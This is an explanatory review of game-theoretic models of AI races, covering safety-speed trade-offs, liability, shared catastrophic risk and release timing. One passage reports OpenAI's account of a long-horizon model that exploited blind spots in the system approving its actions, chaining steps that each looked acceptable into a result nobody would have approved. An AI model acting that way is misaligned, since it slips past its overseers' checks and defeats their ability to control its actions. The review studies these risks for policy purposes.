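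The thresholds for a short race stay the same if a setback hurts both developers instead of only the unsafe one. Adding developers widens the range in which unsafe behaviour spreads and does harm, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

In a long race, regular earnings matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads. Developers may then be more careful than is good for them. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when setbacks are unlikely, the opposite of their advice for a short race. People have since played a version of the game in experiments.

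### Does safety really cost speed?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, explicitly makes the common assumption that higher safety standards are costly and slow a developer down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that racing is the dominant strategy, but it too assumes that racing involves giving up some safety for a competitive advantage.

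But safety can help a developer compete. Some safety work makes a system better at doing what customers ask, and it can prevent serious failures that may bring lawsuits or drive customers to a rival. If these benefits are large, the pressure to neglect safety is weaker than the models suggest.

Customers can make safety less of a disadvantage in the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose the net reduction is only k units, because safer systems win some customers. The leader's safety then rises from Δ/e to Δ/(ke), where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. At the same lead and enmity, the leader is completely safe if k is 0.4 or less. If k is negative,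 safety improves a team's score and competition pushes developers towards more of it. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on α, a parameter that measures how strongly looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. In an example with two players, each values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent if α is 30, 6.7 percent if α is 3 and 0.7 percent if α is 0.3. The players fear catastrophe equally in all three cases.

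Liability works differently, because it applies only after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone cancels out of each racer's decision, since the racer suffers it whoever is responsible. A penalty that only the responsible developer pays does affect the decision. Suppose the winner in the earlier example has to pay L if its AI causes a disaster. The leader's safety becomes (L + (1 + L)Δ)/(L + e). If L is 0.5, half the value of success, safety again rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Overtaking becomes less attractive to the runner-up, because the lower safety it needs to win also makes it more likely to have to pay. Liability is still least effective against the worst disasters, because a developer can pay only what it owns.

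Han and colleagues model reputation as the chance that people discover a product is unsafe and refuse to use it, which leaves its developer with nothing for that round. With their main settings, two safe developers share revenue of 4 a round and pay 1 each for precautions, so each earns 1. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 2.4 if nobody notices. Leaving aside setbacks and the final prize, cutting corners earns less on average than developing safely once the chance of discovery exceeds about 58 percent. Above that level, safe development also earns more against an unsafe rival, so it is the dominant strategy.

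In a short race, however, the chance that unsafe behaviour is discovered no longer affects whether safe behaviour spreads. A developer that expects to win an enormous prize soon can accept losing a few rounds of revenue. Customers therefore have the least influence over the developers that most expect a decisive breakthrough, even if those developers sell ordinary products in the meantime.

Customers can reward only the safety they notice. They quickly see when a system ignores instructions or invents facts, so competition gives developers good reason to fix those faults. They are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped two months of tests for a rare failure mode, because most of them will never encounter it. Such tests delay release and bring little commercial benefit, so the assumption that developers trade safety for speed holds best for the failures that matter most in a deployment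 race.

Removing the trade-off between safety and speed would not necessarily end the race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and two firms choose how far ahead of it to push their systems. Neither firm gains speed by cutting safety work, but each can still gain by going further beyond what is known to be safe. In one version of the model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. Gan distinguishes this kind of shared hazard from the contest for first place.

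## Models in which one disaster harms every developer

If a disaster would ruin every developer, including the one that caused it, each has a selfish reason to be careful. A developer may still race for two reasons. If it slows down, it bears the whole burden of waiting but shares the added safety with its rivals, which is the commons part of the problem. It also gives those rivals a better chance of coming first, which is the contest part. Gan puts both into one model and tries to work out how much each contributes to racing.

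### The cost of one more month

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses what share to use for making its systems more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Keeping a powerful system in use adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds more. If any developer's system causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they had at stake.

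Delay can raise or lower this danger. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. With Gan's settings, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a month of delay makes everyone safer.

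Suppose there are N developers, all level, and V is the reduction in danger if all of them take one more month. (Danger here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks run in each month.) If only one developer waits, the danger falls by V/N, because each developer's systems carry an equal part of it. Against that benefit the developer sets two costs. Its reward arrives a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for leadership, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds. The developer therefore waits only if

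V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the developer's hurdle. Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. The danger then falls by the whole of V and no developer's odds of winning change, so the hurdle is just r.

Gan's calibration has three developers, with r at 0.25 percent a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075. If a developer falls a month behind two level rivals, its chance of the prize drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, a loss of one-twentieth. The prize makes up half of what the developer expects to gain, so it loses 2.5 percent of that total. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Since the developer counts only a third of the reduction in danger, V has to reach three times that, or 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Of this, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard that falls on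 rivals, and 7.5 from the contest. Racing developers thus turn down delays worth up to 33 times what a common rule requires.

### How much of the race is a commons?

To separate the two forces, Gan removes them one at a time. Without the contest, the prize goes to a developer at random, whatever its speed. Without the hazard externality, each developer counts in full the danger that its own research adds, but still competes for the prize. (The 37 months in the table follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

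| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule reduces capability research to almost nothing but makes the takeoff period less than four times as long. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would achieve less, leaving a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

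The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, which suggests that the contest explains 91 percent of the gap. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest means that a developer loses 2.5 percent for a month of delay, and because the developer counts only a third of the danger, that loss adds 7.5 points to its hurdle. Neither 91 nor 39 percent is the true share, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent.

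The inputs of 18 months and 75 percent are judgements from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimates. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and sets κ to the value that makes the model produce that result. The 7.5 percent is therefore the part of the assumed haste left over after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. If real developers hurry because they think the danger is small, this method would attribute their haste to the contest. The result is also sensitive to κ, since halving it alone cuts the share of computing power spent on capability from 50 to 8 percent.

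How much the contest explains also depends on the level of danger. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. Below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push developers to spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which Gan would expect a higher figure, but developers with similar beliefs could race even if being first were worth nothing extra. The contest therefore explains more of the race, and the commons less, when developers think the danger is extreme rather than moderate.

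Better safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but developers offset part of the gain by shifting computing power to capability. If safety research became a quarter more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they devote 61 percent of their computing power to capability, up from 50, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

In the model, open source could slow developers to the pace of a common rule. If every developer immediately published its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and the contest would end. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so the developer would bear the full danger its research added. Both parts of the extra hurdle would then disappear. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in his model is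 a loss of control over AI, so his calculation leaves out any help that published findings might give criminals. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Gan's developers each choose one speed and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, after seeing what the other has done. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

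In a made-up example, a firm moving at full speed raises its own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. The threshold rises at half of full speed, firms discount the future by 15 percent a year, and the hazard is the same however far above the threshold they go. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes, whereas if both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no disaster. The table gives the value of each course to each firm, in years of current profit, when both start at the threshold.

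| Hazard above the threshold, a year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing |

The first boundary is at 5 percent, which is the extra growth the firms get when both race. Below it, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so the race is not a tragedy for them, although it may be one for the public.

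Between 5 and 20 percent, both firms would prefer to pace, but racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 percentage points of profit growth. If the two are level, it gets no safety in return, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Both firms can keep pacing in this range because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too, a credible threat since racing is the best response to a rival that races.

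Above 20 percent, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Both firms would be safe until the rival caught up, and that safety is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up. Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would be at 2.5 and 10 percent.

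A tragedy among the firms is therefore possible only when risk is moderate, and even then it is not inevitable, though the firms must start pacing in time to avoid it. A pause does not make existing systems safe, so if capability is already far above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that in that case the leader may prefer to keep racing.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before the rival can react, and keeps it because the rival can then only match its speed. With the numbers above and a hazard of 10 percent a year, pacing holds if the lag is shorter than about three years and four months. At 6 percent, where pacing is only slightly better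 than racing, it fails once the lag exceeds about eight months. Above 20 percent, pacing can be sustained however long the lag is.

Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company. The case for doing so may be stronger than the model suggests. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released, but a developer can use an internal system to speed up its own research, which makes a secret lead more valuable.

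### Why the size of the disaster can cancel out

The finance scholar David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model a larger disaster does not discourage release at all. Two players can each release an AGI system worth V to whoever releases it first. It costs I to release and works safely with probability π. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

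- Releasing first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from disaster is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the comparison. A developer does better by releasing than by following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, release costs 9 and a disaster would cost each player 900. A player would rather release than follow if V is more than 10, but release has a positive expected value only if V is more than 110. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region". If V is 50, a player expects to lose 54 by releasing and 90 by following. Doubling the cost of disaster widens the region, because the upper figure rises to 210 while the lower stays at 10.

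Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will release if the player does not. Suppose instead that the rival releases with probability q, and that both players get 0 if neither releases. With V at 50, releasing still yields −54, but waiting yields −90q, so the player should wait if q is below 60 percent. If the loss from a disaster is 1,800, the player should wait if q is below 80 percent, so a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive. The loss from a disaster cancels out completely only when the rival is certain to release.

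Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He argues that a country that holds back in a nuclear standoff preserves the peace, so a first strike becomes less attractive as the potential war becomes more destructive. His formula for the standoff is the same as the calculation above with q set to zero.

The models also differ on whether one developer's delay can reduce the danger. In Tan's model it cannot, because the rival immediately releases a system that is just as likely to fail. In Gan's, each of three developers accounts for a third of the danger and can reduce its share by waiting, whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down keeps both firms safe until its rival catches up. The suicide region therefore describes a developer that is sure an equally dangerous rival system is about to appear, and fits less well if the developer has a long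 lead or its rival might also wait.

Tan also considers developers that each think their own system is the safer one. If a player in the example believes that its system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 85 percent, releasing first reduces its expected disaster costs by 45. That is more than the release cost of 9, so it would release even a system with no commercial value. The more it fears disaster, the more eager it is to go first. Two developers can both reason this way, but at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer, so their haste would come from misjudgement.

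Because the shared disaster drops out of the calculation, the prize is the main thing left to change. If the follower received half of it, neither player would gain by being first. In the example, a follower's share of about 48 percent would be enough to make the players wait until release was worthwhile for them jointly.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many arguments for racing also assume that rivals will not hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* replies to two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable, because countries could break out of it too easily and one that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because both sides can retaliate, whereas a country that has not built AGI has nothing to retaliate with. In his view, holding back makes sense only if the chance of disaster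 is well above 50 percent.

The essay answers with a simple model. Winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, and a disaster costs both sides D. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability p. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds, nothing changes. With W at 10 and D at 90, one side's expected payoffs are:

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
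|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back and its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5 percent risk of disaster, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the risk p equals W/(W + D), where W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. Here that threshold is 10 percent. Ash's figure of 50 percent would be right only if the harm from a disaster were no greater than the benefit of winning.

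In both columns, a side that expects its rival to build should build too. The risk of disaster is then the same whether or not it builds, so the risk doesn't affect the choice, as is also true for Tan. The essay and Tan agree about the best reply to a rival that races, but differ over whether a rival might realistically hold back.

Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium and still be hard to reach. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. At 11 percent, just above the point where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, it needs to be about 90 percent sure. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which treats universal acceleration as the only equilibrium, says developers may see falling behind as certain and immediate but catastrophe as only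 possible and further off. A developer that thinks this way would need even more assurance before it held back.

Studies of competition between countries also find that restraint can be stable. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. When the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race. A country that shows restraint in this model still pursues AGI, but at the slower pace, so it gives up less than it would under the pause in the essay. Tan says his own result differs because these countries choose before the race has begun.

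Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions often used to justify racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race risks war between great powers and loss of control over AI, so states should prefer to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country cannot treat its rival's decision as fixed when making its own.

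The objection to the prisoner's dilemma is strongest for a race between a few developers towards one decisive system, if they fear disaster enough and can check on each other. It is weaker for ordinary commercial releases, where separate risks can make releasing the dominant strategy, as with the five developers in the opening section. The essay's author accepts in a comment that the game changes if a losing developer's system can also cause a disaster. If that danger is large enough, holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

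Developers that think the danger is small may be in neither game. In what game theorists call a deadlock, each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, and both are better off if both skip them than if both take them. The short race of Han and colleagues is a deadlock when the risk of a setback is 20 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which each round is a deadlock. The race as a whole is a social dilemma only if the maximum risk that an unsafe developer loses its gains is above about 13 percent.

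Developers may race in any of these games, so their beliefs about the danger and about one another are better evidence of which game they are in than the fact that they are racing. Those beliefs can change. An essay in Time points out that real competitors can talk, make commitments and lobby for regulation, and warns that describing AI as an arms race encourages the researchers and investors who stand to gain from winning. In a stag hunt, that description could do further harm by convincing a developer that its rivals will never hold back, which would give it good reason to race.

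## Models of when to release a system whose faults are unknown

In most of the models so far, developers know how dangerous their systems are. A real developer may not, and waiting gives it time to find out. The value of waiting is the loss a developer can expect to avoid by testing for another month, and the developer should keep testing as long as this value is greater than what it would lose from the month's delay.

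### How long to test

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new system has a serious fault. If it does, each month of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault, which the developer can then repair before releasing the system. Releasing a faulty system would cost the developer 100, and each month of delay costs it 2 in revenue.

The first month of testing is worth 10 (20 percent × 50 percent × 100). If it finds nothing, a fault may still be present, but the developer has reason to be more confident that there is none, so a second month of testing is worth less.

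| Months of testing with nothing found | Chance that the fault is there | Value of another month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 |

Without a rival, the developer should test for three months. Suppose a rival is nearly ready too, and each month it has a 20 percent chance of releasing first and taking customers worth 20. Waiting then costs the developer 6 a month, so it tests for one month and releases with an 11 percent chance that the fault is still there. If the rival releases first, the developer has no lead left to protect and should finish the three months of testing.

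Harm to the public lengthens the ideal testing time, but less than proportionally. If a faulty release would also cost the public 900, each month of testing is worth ten times as much, but the best testing time only doubles to six months, because each month removes about half of the remaining danger. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about competition. In its model, two firms' systems improve with development time, and both firms release before the date that would be best for society.

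More testing before release does not reveal faults that only appear in use. Coding assistants and AI search engines rely on layers of surrounding software, which developers may leave out of these tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that risks in practice therefore often differ from those in theory.

### What a first release can teach

Choi and colleagues compare what a firm learns from testing with what it learns from release. In their two-period model, a firm can release its system at once, which reveals whether the system is safe, and withdraw it after the first period if it is not. Or the firm can test in the first period and release in the second unless the tests find a fault. The tests can miss faults but never raise false alarms.

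Suppose a safe system earns 100 a period, an unsafe one costs the firm 500 in liability, and the chance that the system is unsafe is again 20 percent. If the firm releases at once, it expects to lose 20 in the first period (80 − 100) and earn 80 in the second, because it will carry on only if the system is safe. The total is 60. If it tests first and the tests catch 75 percent of faults, it expects 80 − 25 = 55. Early release is slightly better because it reveals faults that the tests would miss. If the tests caught more than 80 percent of faults, waiting would be better.

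This reasoning assumes the firm can withdraw the system. If it can't, the loss of 20 recurs in the second period and immediate release is worth −40. Choi and colleagues note that the information from an irreversible release has no value, since the firm can't act on it.

They then add a second firm. If both firms release in the first period, they split the market and the liability equally. If only one releases then and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. This first-mover advantage may come from user data or customers' switching costs, for instance. The firms' systems may also share faults, because developers build them with similar methods.

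The table applies the model to three cases, using the same profits, liability and chance of a fault as before. In the first two, tests are perfect and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. In the third, tests catch 85 percent of faults and a first mover keeps 55 percent. Each figure is what one firm expects to earn over both periods.

| | Unrelated faults | Partly shared faults | Identical faults, weaker tests |
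|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 48 | 44 | 26 |
| It releases and its rival waits | 47 | 46 | 24 |
| Both release | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| It waits and its rival releases | 29 | 22 | 36 |

In the first two cases, the firms' joint profit is highest if both wait, because perfect tests already reveal everything that a release would. A first mover's extra customers come from its rival, so they raise its own profit but not the joint profit. When faults are unrelated, each firm does best to do whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues call the worse equilibrium, in which both release, a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". When faults are partly shared, releasing is a dominant strategy, and both firms end up with 34 instead of 44.

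Shared faults make the race more likely because a head start is an advantage only if both systems turn out to be safe and compete in the second period. The chance of that is 64 percent if their faults are unrelated and 72 percent if they are partly shared. But if a first mover kept only 60 percent of the market, waiting would be the dominant strategy in both cases.

Even if the law set liability at the right level, competition could still lead a developer to release its system earlier. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as one way to reduce the first mover's advantage. They think direct regulation may be necessary where fear of missing out drives the race.

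The race also depends on the assumption that two firms releasing together split the liability, which fits harms that grow with the number of customers. If a faulty system instead cost its developer 500 regardless of how many customers it had, a firm in the second case would expect to lose 16 when both released, so only one would release early.

In the third case the problem is reversed, because the firms would jointly do best to release but each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Their systems have identical faults, so each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe, and each would like the other to go first. A firm may also wait when faults are unrelated, hoping that its rival's system will fail and leave it the whole market. A firm that holds back may therefore be acting in its own interest rather than to protect others.

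The model predicts races to the bottom at lower chances of a fault, too little early release at higher ones, and no early release at the highest, where no firm should release early. Choi and colleagues calculate the boundaries between these ranges for a failure that costs a firm only as much as a safe system earns in one period. At a 60 percent chance of a fault, a race can occur if the first mover keeps more than 75 percent of the market. When the chance of a fault is above about 73 percent, no firm releases early.

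### States that deploy before they understand

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon, before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two states gain knowledge at an unpredictable pace. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which measures the enmity between the two states.

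Waiting carries a risk even if the two states are level. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and both intend to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.15. If deploying a weaker version now had a 40 percent chance of ending the race, it would avoid 40 percent of that loss, or 0.06. A state would therefore accept up to a 6 percent chance of disaster, although both would be better off if neither took the risk.

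Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, also with enmity at 0.3, the states can refrain from using their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster is above about 20 percent, but they always use them if it is below about 17 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and when enmity is high even small ones are more likely to help, because the states would have deployed anyway.

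*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that falling behind can make a state more careful or less careful. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing will gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the shared risk would fall.

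### Releasing to defenders first

A developer can also choose who gets a system first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that find software weaknesses, helping both the people who repair the weaknesses and those who exploit them. In the model, a laboratory decides how many weeks defenders will have the system before everyone else.

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. The paper's estimates for two of Anthropic's models imply these average times for a single flaw:

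| Who has the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview | Weeks until attackers are ready | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Claude Opus 4.6) | 12 | 13 |
| Everybody | 7 | 10 |
| Defenders only | 12 | 10 |

Giving everybody the newer model speeds up both sides but leaves the attackers ahead, so defenders ship first only if they get a head start. Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 weaknesses in the Firefox browser before the public release.

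The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. One language model simulated all five experts who estimated what each model can do, and Landolt and colleagues chose a cost of delay at which a limited head start would be best. They also model only one laboratory. If a rival publicly released a comparable system after eight weeks, attackers would have it too, so competition can cut a head start short even if the first laboratory keeps to its plan.

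### The case for learning by deployment

OpenAI defends gradual public release as a way to learn about safety. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which led it to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

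OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the tests before deployment had missed, while a small number of people inside the company were using it. In one case, each step looked acceptable on its own, but together the steps led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

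This is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss, although it is OpenAI's own account. It supports a small, closely watched deployment better than a wide release, because the company had few users to protect and could shut off access.

Whether a gradual release works depends first on how often a fault appears. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A developer who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the fault existed would lower that estimate to about 18 percent after a clean trial. With 100,000 users, the developer can expect about ten cases. Finding the fault this way does little harm if each case is a deleted file, but it comes too late if each is a disaster.

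Someone also has to notice the failure. OpenAI's model had found blind spots in the system that approved its actions, and checking each action separately would not have revealed the problem. The developer must then be able to act. It can switch off a system that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded or undo a theft that the system made possible.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn about failures that cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. It proposes AI agents that ask a human mentor for help and gradually become self-sufficient. Developers have no mentor who already knows how a new system fails, so they have to rely on tests, small trials and waiting for safety research.

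*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model. When a technology is irreversible, restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the news is bad. The paper proposes speed limits that a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It also concedes that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. A good record is weaker evidence about rare disasters, for the same reason that a trial with 1,000 users and no failures is.

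Small trials can sometimes provide the lessons of a full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about businesses that adopt AI, argues that early deployment is not always a way of learning. A well-designed pilot can be valuable without full-scale use, and lessons from full-scale use may not carry over to the next system. Regulators could require such a pilot. According to Choi and colleagues, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose separate rules for experiments and for public release, because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the danger.

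Competition weakens the case for gradual release in another way. A developer learns from one stage only if it studies the results before moving to the next, and each pause gives a rival a chance to get ahead. The rival in the first example, which cut testing from three months to one, could shorten these pauses for the same reason.

### Who pays to find the faults?

When systems share faults, what one developer learns about those faults is useful to all developers. Suppose finding a particular failure mode costs 3, and knowing about it would save each of five developers 2. The discovery is worth 10 to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone.

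A developer that has found a fault may keep it secret. Publishing it would mean admitting that the product was unsafe and giving rivals free research. It might also help attackers. Landolt and colleagues note that attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs.

In the third case above, where the two firms' systems have identical faults, keeping test results secret makes waiting less valuable. Each firm's tests miss 15 percent of faults, but if the two sets of tests are independent, both miss a given fault only 2.25 percent of the time. Sharing results would raise the value of waiting from 26 to 39 for each firm, above the 30 each would get if both released immediately. But in the model, a firm that finds a fault gains nothing by warning its rival, because the rival's losses do not affect it. Outside the model, a disaster could damage the whole industry, which gives a firm some reason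 to warn its rival.

Independent researchers can supply only part of the missing evidence about faults. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that little research outside companies examines the security and reliability problems of deployed systems. The developers with the least incentive to publish therefore hold much of the evidence.

Stafford and colleagues warn that sharing a small safety improvement can also do harm, because it may lead a rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their work until they can reduce the risk substantially. This concern doesn't apply to warnings that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, since those give the developer a reason to delay deployment.

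Rivals may share more if they get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. To share knowledge of faults, developers could most simply swap test results, but each would have to trust that its rival was reporting everything it had found.

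## What would show that a race is making deployment less safe

An accident proves little about a race, because a developer can test a system for as long as it should and still cause one. In the first example of the previous section, a developer with no rival stopped testing after three months, when a 3 percent chance of a serious fault remained. Across 30 such releases, the chance of at least one faulty system is about 60 percent, even if nobody hurries. An early release also proves little, because the developer may have misjudged the danger or may be right that the benefits outweigh it. To blame a race, an investigator has to show that the developer would have been more careful without rivals. To call the race a tragedy of the commons, the investigator also has to show that all the developers would have been better off if they had all been more careful.

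### Other reasons for an early or faulty release

Overconfidence can look much like racing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas the developers in most race models know the danger and accept it to move faster.

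Competition can also cause overconfidence. After Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing modified its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because modification was faster and cheaper. It later gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Airbus had created the original pressure, but the people who approved the later changes may not have thought they were trading safety for speed. Barkett and colleagues chose the disasters they studied because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they accept that such cases show how this drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

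Some accidents are ordinary engineering failures. When a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators faced contradictory readings and a combination of faults that their training had not covered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat organisational failure and competition as separate causes of AI accidents. They add that competition does not always reduce safety, so anyone who blames it for an accident has to show its effect in that case.

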